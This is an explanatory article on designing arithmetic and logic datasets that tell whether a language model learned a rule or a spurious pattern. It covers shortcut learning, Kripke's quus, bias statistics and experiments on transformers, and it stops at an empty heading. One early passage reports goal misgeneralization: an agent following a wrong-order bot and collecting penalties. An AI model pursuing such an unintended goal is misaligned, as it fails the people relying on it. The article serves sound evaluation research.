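# Building misleading-pattern datasets to test whether language models learn a rule or a spurious regularity in arithmetic and logic

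## What misleading-pattern datasets are for

A misleading-pattern dataset is a set of problems used to test which of two procedures a language model has learned when both give the right answers on the training data. One is the real procedure, such as evaluating an arithmetic expression in full. The other relies on a regularity in the examples that happens to produce the same answers. Researchers train or prompt a model on problems where the two procedures agree, test it on problems where they give different answers, and infer from its responses which one it follows. Arithmetic and logic suit this method because a short program can compute both the correct answer and the answer the regularity would give.

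Suppose that every training expression is a bracket plus a product, and that the product always contains a factor equal to zero. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, built a set like this, with items such as

(2+3) + (−1−4+5) × (10+6+2−8) = 5

The middle bracket equals zero, so the product is zero and the answer is 2+3. A model that evaluates the whole expression gets 5, but a model that adds up the first bracket and ignores the rest also gets 5, and will stay right as long as the middle bracket equals zero. If one digit is changed so that the middle bracket is (−1−4+6), the product is 10 and the correct answer is 15, but the second model still answers 5.

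The same problem occurs in AI safety, with more at stake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that received correct feedback throughout training but learned an unintended goal, because that goal had earned the same rewards as the intended one. In one case, an agent in a simulated world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties. The paper's general account also fits the zero-factor case: two settings of a model's parameters both score well in training but differ on the test data, and the model's built-in biases and chance determine which one training produces. An evaluator can write down the unintended procedure for sums, whereas identifying the agent's goal in the sphere example takes some interpretation.

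### Rule, pattern, and two kinds of item

The task rule, f, is the procedure that defines the correct answer f(x) for every problem x, such as addition or operator precedence. The misleading pattern, g, is a regularity other than the task rule that gives the correct answer on some problems, often on all the training problems. In the zero-factor case, f evaluates the expression and g adds up the first bracket. An agreeing item is a problem with f(x) = g(x), and a disagreeing item is one with f(x) ≠ g(x). The pattern answer is the answer a model would give if it followed g, which is 5 in the altered sum above.

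These labels depend on the answers, not on how the item looks. Another expression from the same set is (1+6) + (−3+3) × (−1−3+9−5) = 7. Changing (−3+3) to (−3+4) makes the middle bracket nonzero, but the answer is still 7 because the last bracket happens to be zero. The pattern looks broken, but this is still an agreeing item, so a model's answer to it doesn't show whether the model learned the rule or the pattern. It is easier to mislabel items this way in logic, where there are only two possible answers. If every training formula ends in "and False", then "always answer False" is correct for all of them. Changing the ending to "and True" still leaves many formulas false, such as (False or False) and (False or True) and True.

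An evaluator can fix f and g before looking at any model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), for example, derives the correct comparison rule and its rivals from the structure of the task, then tests which of them best fits a model's behaviour. However, a good fit does not identify the computation inside the model.

### Why a random split cannot tell them apart

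The usual way to test a trained model is to measure its accuracy on a randomly held-out part of the data. This catches a model that has only memorized the training answers, but not one that has learned a spurious regularity, because the held-out problems come from the same distribution as the training problems and so share that regularity.

Let p be the share of test items on which the rule f and the spurious regularity g give the same answer. A model that computes f scores 100%, while a model that computes g scores p because it gets the other items wrong. If f and g agree on every item in the pool, then p = 1 for any random split and both models score 100%. A larger test set would not distinguish them, because the extra items come from the same pool.

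In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched places, so it had been using location. Nothing in the training data could have shown that shape was the intended rule.

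Theory offers no rescue here. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out the standard guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its n training examples. If that rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a pattern of 20 bits, 1,600 training items and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.2%. This guarantee holds even if the learner has picked g, and the learner does pick g whenever g is shorter than f and fits the training data. Neural networks only loosely resemble this kind of learner, but the limitation is general. Two predictors can both fit the training data, have comparable guarantees and disagree everywhere else.

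A random split can help distinguish a rule from a spurious pattern when the pool contains items on which the two give different answers, in proportion to how many there are. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network (a type that predates today's language models) to add nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, supplying the correct earlier digits as it predicted each new one. They worried about what it had learned, since adding each column without carrying gives the right answer whenever no carry arises. Ignoring carries cannot explain 99% accuracy, because nearly half the columns in random nine-digit sums receive a carry. But a procedure that works out each carry from only the two columns to the right could reach that accuracy. It fails only when both of those columns sum to nine and a carry arrives from beyond them, which affects roughly one digit in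 two hundred. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged that they did not know how far their network was from the correct algorithm, and that finding out would require test data very different from the training data.

Misleading patterns can also arise without anyone planting them. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of BERT, an early and small language model, on generated logic problems, each a list of facts and if-then rules with a statement to prove or reject. The researchers sampled problems in two ways. They either drew the facts and rules first and computed what follows, or decided first what is true and then drew facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any problem in the space. After training on the first kind, BERT scored between 95.5% and 99.9% on held-out problems of that kind, depending on the number of reasoning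 steps, but only 57.3% on six-step problems of the second kind, where guessing would get 50%. BERT can represent a correct solution, since the researchers constructed by hand a set of weights that solves all these problems. They attribute the failure to BERT's use of statistical features of the problems. The simplest is the number of rules, as problems with more than 40 rules more often have the answer "true". A high score on held-out problems sampled the same way as the training data therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the rules of logic. The figures are for BERT and should not be carried over to current models.

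### Three explanations of a right answer

Besides following the rule or the pattern, a model can memorise, which means answering from stored training examples, or close neighbours of them, without a general procedure. The distinction between memorisation and rule-following is a little blurred. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that even someone who adds 42 and 57 by columns relies on remembering that 2+7 is 9 and 4+5 is 9. They count a model as following a rule if the facts it needs form a finite set that a training set of reasonable size can cover. A hundred single-digit sums and the handling of carries are enough for addition of any length, whereas a list of whole sums would be infinite.

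On the training problems all three explanations predict the same thing. They come apart when the data change:

| Explanation | New agreeing item | New disagreeing item | Item with no close neighbours in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | right | right | right |
| Misleading pattern | right | wrong, with the pattern answer | right if the item agrees |
| Memorisation | right if a close neighbour has the same answer | usually wrong, with no fixed answer | usually wrong |

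The middle column assumes an item unlike anything in the training data, an assumption that is easy to violate. The altered sum from the start of this section differs by one digit from a training item whose answer was 5, so a model would answer 5 whether it skipped the product or recalled that item. A fresh expression such as (4+7) + (3−1) × (2+6) is better because the rule gives 27, the pattern gives 11, and the training data has no similar item whose answer the model could recall.

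In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The misleading pattern was whether the largest number was odd or even. One test set contained only items where this matched the correct answer, and the other contained only items where it didn't. One-layer models trained on data in which 70% or 90% of items matched averaged 90–100% on the first set and 1–20% on the second. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the much lower scores on the second set show that the models' errors followed the misleading pattern.

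In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) identify memorisation by high accuracy on puzzles the model has seen, together with failure on slightly altered versions that keep the same principle and difficulty. The high accuracy is necessary because a model that could not solve the original puzzle would also fail the altered one. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who does which. The models they trained, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, memorised heavily but also got better at puzzles they had never seen, including ones with more or fewer characters than in training. A model that has memorised puzzles may therefore have learned something else as well. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* makes a similar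 point about patterns, noting that a heuristic and an exact computation may coexist in one model.

It is harder to tell whether a model has memorised answers or learned a pattern when nobody knows what was in its training data. The best recent attempt to do so concerns language, not arithmetic. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) asks why models can often still judge whether one sentence follows from another after all the nouns are removed. If the cause is memorisation, removing the nouns should reduce accuracy least on items whose text was in the training data. If the cause is a pattern, accuracy should fall least on items with telltale cue words, whether or not their text was in the training data, until those words are removed too. Exposure to the text in training made no consistent difference. The average effect across 80 comparisons was −0.8 points, and the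 few clear differences ran in both directions. The researchers then tested eight models on 368 new items that none of them could have seen. All eight did better on items written with the usual cues than on those without, and removing the cue words reversed the advantage. This is strong evidence that the models rely on a pattern for this task.

### Where the model meets the pattern, and how to score it

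A model can pick up a rule or a pattern through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen dataset, which changes its parameters. With in-context learning, the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters.

The second route is enough for a model to pick up a misleading pattern. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values before it answered. The intended rule was to ask only for missing values, but all ten examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question first" equally well. Gopher behaved correctly with one or three unknowns. When given 6 + 2, however, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the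 value once all variables were known.

Yin and colleagues report two scores for each route. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test items where the pattern holds, and misleading accuracy is accuracy on items where the researchers have broken it. A model that follows f should do well on both, while one that follows g should have high clean accuracy but fail almost all the broken items, provided f and g give different answers on them.

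A gap between the two scores does not by itself show that a model follows the pattern, because breaking a pattern often makes the item harder as well. Removing a zero factor, for example, adds a multiplication to the problem. A model that tries to work out all of (4+7) + (3−1) × (2+6) but slips in the multiplication gets the misleading item wrong, just as a pattern-follower does. The wrong answers are worth keeping because they can help distinguish the two. The model that slips might answer 25 instead of 27, while the pattern-follower would answer 11.

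### Four ways to intervene

To pull the explanations apart, an evaluator has to change something, and there are four places to do it.

- **Break the pattern at test.** Train on agreeing items and test on disagreeing ones, as with the non-zero factor.
- **Withhold a region of training problems.** Remove a block of neighbouring problems from training and test only inside it, as Hu and colleagues did by cutting squares out of the grid of possible sums.
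- **Replace the rule in training.** Train the model on answers from a rule that contradicts the real one and see whether it applies the new rule to other kinds of problem, a method that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, call misleading fine-tuning.
- **Change the prompt.** Leave the parameters alone and vary the examples, symbols or story around the problem, as *Semantic Deception* (2025) does by setting plain additions in more and more distracting contexts.

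## Choosing the rule and the pattern that imitates it

Designing a misleading-pattern dataset starts with a few short programs. One computes the task rule, and each of the others computes a possible misleading pattern. The evaluator runs them all on every problem the generator can produce, or on a large sample, and counts how often each pattern's output matches the rule's. The problems where they match can go into the training set and the rest into the test set.

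### Counting agreements in a+b×c

Take expressions of the form a+b×c, where each letter stands for a digit. The task rule is ordinary precedence, with multiplication first. An obvious rival is to work from left to right, as many cheap calculators do:

```
def precedence(a, b, c):     return a + b * c
def left_to_right(a, b, c):  return (a + b) * c
```

The left-to-right result expands to a×c + b×c, so the two functions agree exactly when a = a×c, which means a = 0 or c = 1. With digits from 1 to 9, a is never 0, so the functions agree only when c = 1, which is 81 of 729 expressions, or 11%. With digits from 0 to 9, they agree on 190 of 1,000, or 19%.

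A model that worked from left to right would therefore score only 11% on a random sample of the expressions without zeros. An unfiltered dataset would reveal this error at once, so the evaluator has to create the misleading pattern by training only on items for which both methods give the same answer. There are only 81 such items, few enough that a model could memorise them (Yin and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,600 examples). If a and b can run from 1 to 99 while c stays at 1, there are 9,801.

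A model trained only on items with c = 1 could also learn to drop the last factor and answer a+b, which is right for 4+5×1 and every other item in the set. The evaluator can exclude this possibility by adding items with a = 0, b nonzero and c above 1. On 0+3×4, precedence and left-to-right evaluation both give 12, but dropping the last factor gives 3. The training set still needs the items with c = 1, because "ignore the first number" fits every item with a = 0.

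| Item | Precedence | Left to right | Drop the last factor | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4+5×1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | training |
| 0+3×4 | 12 | 12 | 3 | training |
| 2+3×4 | 14 | 20 | 5 | test |

The test item 2+3×4 works well because all three procedures give different answers. Other items separate precedence from left-to-right evaluation but not from dropping the last factor. On 2+0×4, for example, left-to-right evaluation gives 8, but the other two procedures both give 2. Of the 1,000 expressions of the form a+b×c with digits from 0 to 9, 729 separate all three procedures. These are the expressions in which a and b are nonzero and c is not 1.

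The rule and the pattern agree much more often in logic. Most programming languages read "A or B and C" as A or (B and C), while a left-to-right reading gives (A or B) and C. The two readings differ only when A is true and C is false, so they agree on six of the eight possible assignments. The correct answer is True on both of the others, so a model that always answers True would get full marks on a test made up only of disagreeing items. Putting half of the test formulas inside "not (...)" reverses their correct answers and lowers that model's score to 50%.

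Rival patterns are harder to think of for ordinary text than for arithmetic. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, uses a language model to help find them. The model reads batches of training samples without their labels, so the surface patterns it proposes are only candidates. Each comes with a true-or-false expression that a computer can run on any input, so an evaluator can test the pattern against the data by counting, as with any other rival.

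### Valid simplifications and false rules

A regularity in the data can also allow a valid simplification. In Yin and colleagues' expressions, one factor of the product is always zero. A solver can check that a factor is zero before skipping the product, or skip the product every time without checking. Both methods avoid the multiplication and give the same answers on the training items.

Skipping the multiplication is an error only if the solver hasn't checked for a zero factor. A solver that checks first, and multiplies when no factor is zero, computes the task rule on every possible input, so no test item can distinguish it from the rule. Programming languages do something similar when they evaluate "False and ..." without reading the rest. Yin and colleagues planted the zeros as something a capable solver should notice to reduce the work. High accuracy or unusually short working on zero-factor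 items is therefore not evidence of a false rule. The evaluator has to define the rival rule as skipping the multiplication whether or not a factor is zero, and test it on items with no zero factor.

In intermediate cases, a model can also check the wrong thing. In both of the expressions quoted earlier from this dataset, the bracket that equals zero, (−1−4+5) or (−3+3), begins with a minus sign. If that were so throughout the training set, a model could learn to skip the product whenever the middle bracket starts with a minus. It would still correctly get 27 for (4+7) + (3−1) × (2+6), and the evaluator would conclude that it had learned the rule. To expose this shortcut, the test needs nonzero middle brackets that begin with a minus, such as (−1−4+6).

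### Quus, and why a test excludes only named rivals

One could go on inventing rivals like this indefinitely. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a famous argument on that fact in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more is asked for 68+57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because all along this person has used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

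x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus, so past answers cannot show which one the person meant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that, for the sceptic, a general instruction is as open to a deviant reading as the plus sign. The sceptic therefore rejects the answer that the person learned a method, such as adding in columns and carrying, which Sider lists among the candidates in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. The sceptic can also resist an appeal to what the person is disposed to say about larger numbers. People can only deal with numbers up to some size, so the sceptic can redefine quus to depart from addition beyond that size. The simplicity of addition does not answer the sceptic either. Simplicity may be a reason to believe one hypothesis over another,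 but the sceptic is asking what fact would make either of them true.

Evaluators need only one premise of Kripke's argument, that a finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. His conclusion, which concerns meaning, is much more radical. Kripke's sceptic does not dispute arithmetic and grants that the person's memory and calculation are faultless, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. In a dataset, the evaluator's code defines the plus sign, and the correct answer is 125.

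Even the small a+b×c example shows the scale of this. If a model has answered all 190 agreeing items correctly, 810 expressions with digits from 0 to 9 remain. If each could have any answer from 0 to 90, the range of the correct ones, there are 91^810 ways to fill them in, a number with 1,587 digits. Nearly all of these are arbitrary lists that no one would expect a network to learn, but some are less strange. For example, "If c is 1, add the first two numbers; otherwise multiply the last two" fits both kinds of training item in the table above, but gives 12 for 2+3×4 instead of 14.

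A test can exclude an alternative procedure only if that procedure and the rule give different answers on some of the test items. A model that answers 14 to 2+3×4, and does as well on many similar items, is not working from left to right or dropping the last factor. It could still be using a procedure that follows operator precedence for single-digit numbers but fails for three-digit numbers. It is therefore sensible to claim only that the test excludes specific alternatives, and to name them.

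Rival rules with a cut-off, like quus, are realistic for language models. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to model evaluation, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. In their addition experiments, models were almost perfectly accurate up to the longest numbers they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond that length. This suggests that evaluators should routinely include "correct up to the training length" among the rival rules.

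Barman and colleagues also tested whether correct sums come from the intended procedure. They gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit, asked them to write out every step and then the sum, and scored the steps and the sum separately. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of steps. At 35 digits it got 39% of the sums right. The 66 correct sums with faulty steps show that a right answer is weak evidence about which procedure produced it, even when the prompt states the procedure. The model didn't necessarily use a false rule, since it may have added the numbers in some other valid way and written the steps out badly. Scoring the steps gives the evaluator more evidence, although the steps are also finite data.

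### Auditing a generator for patterns nobody planted

Besides the patterns that the evaluator plants, a generator can produce regularities by accident. These can spoil a test by letting the model succeed without using the rule, or by leading it to an error that the evaluator then blames on the planted pattern.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a simple statistical check. They define a competency problem as one in which no feature of the input carries any information about the label on its own. If there are two equally common labels, each has a probability of 0.5 given any one feature. They write mainly about language, where, for example, the word "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews. A reader who understands the language doesn't judge a review by that word alone, so a dataset meant to test understanding should not reward doing so.

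To check a feature, take the n items that contain it and find the share p̂ of them that carry a given label. If p₀ is the share expected when the feature is uninformative, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

A large z means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the association. The threshold must be stricter when many features are tested, since some will look informative by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. At a significance level of 0.01, about 280 words would have passed by chance, so they divided 0.01 by 28,000 (the Bonferroni correction). A very large number of words still passed.

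Suppose a generator of boolean formulas produces 400 that begin with "not", and 230 of these are true. Then p̂ is 0.575 and z is 3.0. If the evaluator is checking 50 features, the corrected threshold is about 3.5, so this feature passes. With 1,600 such formulas and the same share of true ones, z would be 6.0 and the feature would fail. A feature can therefore pass because the sample is too small to establish a bias that is present.

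Generating more data makes a bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. Gardner and colleagues show this with a model of a biased data collector who starts from balanced data but rejects an item with probability r whenever it has a certain feature and the "wrong" label. Among the remaining items with that feature, the share with the favoured label is 1/(2 − r), whatever the size of the dataset. A programmer who discards "uninteresting" formulas from a generator's output can introduce the same kind of bias.

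The assumption behind the test needs some care in logic and arithmetic, where a single feature can legitimately predict the answer. If a single pair of brackets encloses everything before a final "and False", the task rule always makes the formula false. A high z here means that there is an easy way to get the answer, but not that this way is invalid. The evaluator still has to decide whether to balance the feature, remove it or keep it as a valid simplification.

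The test also checks features one at a time, so it may miss features that predict the answer only in combination. A rough way to catch such combinations is to train a model on only part of each problem. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small model given only the second sentence of each SNLI pair reached 61.6% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% with both sentences. For a logic dataset, the evaluator could train a model on only the if-then rules or only the facts. The further its accuracy is above chance, the more that part reveals about the answer.

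A model does not always use a detectable clue, as Xin (2026) argues in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*. The paper audits GooseReason-0.7M, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the right option is genuine text and the wrong ones are machine-written. A classifier that saw only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, could tell right options from wrong ones slightly better than chance (it scored 0.562, where 0.5 is guessing). Xin then trained one model on the original questions and another on paraphrased versions without the clue. The first was no more likely than the second to be misled by genuine-looking wrong options. The distinction between detection and use is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the models had barely learned the task and their results could hardly show which clues they would rely on. Each model was trained only once,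 for 60 steps, and both scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the paraphrased questions.

### What the number of rules gives away in SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues provide much better evidence that a model used an unplanned pattern. In their study, BERT learned one distribution of logic problems and failed on another. The problems come from SimpleLogic, a deliberately simple problem space. Each problem uses 5 to 30 of 150 adjectives, in facts such as "Alice is happy" and if-then rules with one to three conditions, and takes at most six reasoning steps to solve. The adjectives carry no meaning, and the sentences follow a fixed template.

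Zhang and colleagues could not pick problems uniformly from this space, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They therefore used the two sampling methods described earlier, drawing either the rules or the truth values first, and made 560,000 problems with each, 80,000 for every depth from zero to six. Models trained on either kind of problem failed to generalize to the other. BERT trained on truth-first problems, for example, scored 99.9% on new two-step problems of the same kind but 53.0% on two-step rules-first problems. A model trained on a mixture of the two still failed to generalize, getting 95.6% of six-step problems right on the mixture but only 55.2% on a slight variant of the truth-first method that allowed more alternative proofs.

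One clue BERT can use is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so for a given set of facts, more rules tend to mean more provable statements. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. More facts also tend to mean more provable statements. A less obvious clue is what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor, roughly the average number of conditions per rule, with each fact counted as a rule of length one. Rules with more conditions are harder to trigger, so a higher branching factor makes "true" less likely.

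To find out whether BERT used the number of rules, they built a balanced dataset in which half of the problems at each number of rules, up to 80, had the answer "true". They kept the size of the dataset and the spread of rule counts as they were, because otherwise the problems with many rules would almost have disappeared. The results for six-step problems were:

| Training data | Tested on rules-first | Tested on balanced | Tested on truth-first |
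|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

Zhang and colleagues hold that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the fall from 95.5% to 88.3%. That claim is slightly too strong, because the model trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on the balanced problems, so part of the 7.2-point fall may come from those problems being harder. The last column is more persuasive, because balancing a single feature raised accuracy by almost 11 points on a distribution that neither model had seen. Accuracy there was still far below the level on familiar problems, as one would expect if BERT was also using other clues.

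### Why removing several clues at once is hard

Balancing by discarding problems gets expensive quickly. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some feature value have the answer "true". Only 1 − p of them are false, and the balanced set needs half to be false, so to end up with as many problems as before the evaluator must generate at least

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Balancing the number of rules up to 80 took ten times the original data, or 5.6 million problems. Going up to 110 would have taken more than a hundred times.

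Combining features pushes p closer to 1. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true", and k is about 5.5. If the branching factor also lies between 2.65 and 2.75, the share rises to 97.5% and k to 20. If the problems also have exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and k is 55.6. These are lower bounds, since other combinations of values may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that jointly removing such features is computationally infeasible, and add that many of them may be too complex to identify.

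That argument applies to discarding problems, but an evaluator can also edit them. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, took problems from the same generators and made a near-copy of each with the opposite answer. For example, to make a provable problem unprovable, they removed rules or facts until the proof no longer worked, then added others to keep the counts similar. The correlation between the number of rules and the answer was 0.277 in the original data, −0.247 in the edited copies, and 0.019 in the two sets combined.

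The reversal in the copies fits a result from Gardner and colleagues on small edits. Let s be the probability that an edit changes the label, and e the probability that it changes the feature in question. Edited items are free of the original bias when (1 + e)/s = 2, so if edits rarely change any one feature, about half of them should change the label. If every edit changes the label, the bias reverses, and the evaluator has to mix the edited items with the originals to cancel it.

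Vompa and Tammet report that their editing method is difficult to implement and doesn't fully separate the more complex structural features from the answer. Previous work had matched provable and unprovable problems by how deep a search backwards from the query has to go. Vompa and Tammet found that the unprovable problems were still mostly shallow when depth was measured forwards from the facts, so a model could use forward depth to help guess the answer.

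Removing clues can also leave a model with too little to learn from. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers on rules-first problems and tested them on truth-first ones of up to six steps. Adding the edited problems raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 7.1 points for models that also learned to write out the reasoning. For models that did not, the average change was −0.6 points, with an uncertainty of nearly eight points either way. Vompa and Tammet argue that if a model can reduce its training error only through spurious correlations, removing them leaves it with no usable signal.

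## Deciding how often the pattern holds in the training data

The pattern rate, r, is the share of training items on which the misleading pattern gives the correct answer. The rest are counterexamples, which are disagreeing items labelled with the task rule's answer. When r is 1, every training item fits both the rule and the pattern, so a model's answers to disagreeing test items show which of the two it follows when the training data favours neither. When r is below 1, the training data includes counterexamples, and the test shows whether the model learned from them.

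A few counterexamples may do little to make a model learn the rule instead of the pattern. At a pattern rate of 99%, a training set of 16,384 items contains about 164 counterexamples, and a model that only follows the pattern scores 99%. It can reach 100% by memorising the exceptions, so even a perfect training score doesn't show that it has learned the rule.

Training does not maximise accuracy directly, though. It lowers a loss that depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. On a yes-or-no task, a model that knows only the pattern does best by giving the pattern answer a probability of r. Its average loss is then

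−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

compared with ln 2, or about 0.693, for guessing.

| Pattern rate | Counterexamples in 16,384 items | Loss from following the pattern | Reduction compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4,915 | 0.611 | 12% |
| 90% | 1,638 | 0.325 | 53% |
| 99% | 164 | 0.056 | 92% |

When the pattern holds in 70% of training examples, learning it lowers the loss only slightly, and the model can still lower the loss a lot by learning the rule. At 99%, learning the pattern alone removes nearly all of the loss.

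### When the pattern always holds

When the pattern holds in 100% of the training data, which rule a model learns can vary a great deal from one training run to the next. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. Each valid training string nests properly, like `(()())`, and each invalid one has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `(()(`, so a model can classify every training string correctly by either checking the nesting or comparing the two counts. The test strings, such as `)(()`, have equal counts but close a bracket before opening it. Li and colleagues treated nesting as the correct rule, so a model that always compares counts scores 0% on these strings.

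All 270 models scored at least 99% on new ordinary strings. On the 1,000 strings where the two rules disagree, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, including only three that scored 100%. The number of layers mattered most. Of the 66 models that always compared counts, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer model learned nesting. Weight decay, a training setting that penalises large parameters, also had a strong effect. It pushed one- and three-layer models towards counting and two-layer models towards nesting.

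Results also depended on the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. Li and colleagues trained 15 models at each combination of settings, using five sets of initial parameters and three data orders. Changing only the initial parameters or only the data order often moved accuracy on the disagreeing strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. A single run is therefore not enough to show what an architecture tends to learn.

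Li and colleagues conclude that models fall into distinct groups, each following a systematic rule. Their figures only partly support this, since 53% of the runs settled below 20% or above 80%. In one group, eighteen one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, called a disagreeing string valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. That shortcut fails on half of the invalid training strings, so the models could not have been relying on it on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar strings. An evaluator should therefore keep a candidate pattern on the list even if it fits the training data badly.

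Averages can hide this kind of split. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the misleading pattern moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Every question in training fitted both, but the other training sentences had structures that favoured one or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on test items where the rule and the pattern give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from models that apply neither rule consistently, or from a mixture of models that each apply one rule perfectly.

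In the same study, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some runs doing well, others failing, and few in between.

### Predicting a run's choice from its attention

Li and colleagues also asked whether they could predict a model's choice before showing it any disagreeing strings. They looked at attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on other positions in its input by giving each one a weight. In some models, a head's weights separated positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all others. A model needs this information to check nesting but not to count brackets.

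Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the disagreeing strings. About a third of the models that scored above 50% had no such head. Given one model that followed nesting and one that did not, the presence of such a head ranked them correctly with a probability of 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. Depth, number of heads and weight decay together ranked them even better, at 0.95. But for combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, these settings were barely better than guessing (0.54), while the presence of such a head still gave 0.73.

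An attention head can predict that a model will follow the nesting rule without helping the model follow it. When Li and colleagues made all the heads spread their attention evenly, models with one of the two main types of predictive head followed the rule more often. Attention patterns can therefore help an evaluator decide which runs to examine, but they cannot replace test items on which the competing rules give different answers.

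### How variety can weaken a pattern without counterexamples

Two training sets with the same pattern rate can lead a model to learn different rules. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a copying task in which the pattern holds on every training item. Each sequence contains a marker twice, and the model has to predict the symbol that followed its first appearance. In the sequence b k T m c a T, the marker is T and the answer is m.

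In training, the number of filler symbols before the first marker always equals the number between the copied symbol and the second marker (two in this example). The answer is therefore always the middle symbol of the sequence, and a model can copy it without looking for the first marker. In the test sequences the two numbers differ, so the middle symbol is usually wrong.

Let q(ℓ) be the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. The theorem depends on the ratio

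R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ]

where the maximum and the sum run over all the lengths in the training set. If every sequence has the same filler length, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues proved that there are two thresholds, both proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different markers. When R is below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly from any arrangement. When R is above the upper one, it fails on some arrangements.

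The proof also shows why variety helps. The network has to learn the middle position separately for each length, for example by linking position 9 to position 5, so mixing many lengths gives each of these links only a small share of the training signal. The link from a marker to whatever followed it earlier is the same at every length, so it keeps its full strength. Adding markers also divides the training signal for the position links, so the thresholds fall as N rises.

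The theorem covers a one-layer network that receives a single large update to each of its two weight matrices. In an experiment with ordinary training, a three-layer transformer showed a similar but more gradual change. The result probably doesn't apply to patterns that work identically on every item. In Yin and colleagues' zero-factor expressions, the pattern "add up the first bracket and ignore the rest" needs no separate link for each length, so longer or more varied expressions would not weaken it in the same way.

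### What happens when training includes counterexamples

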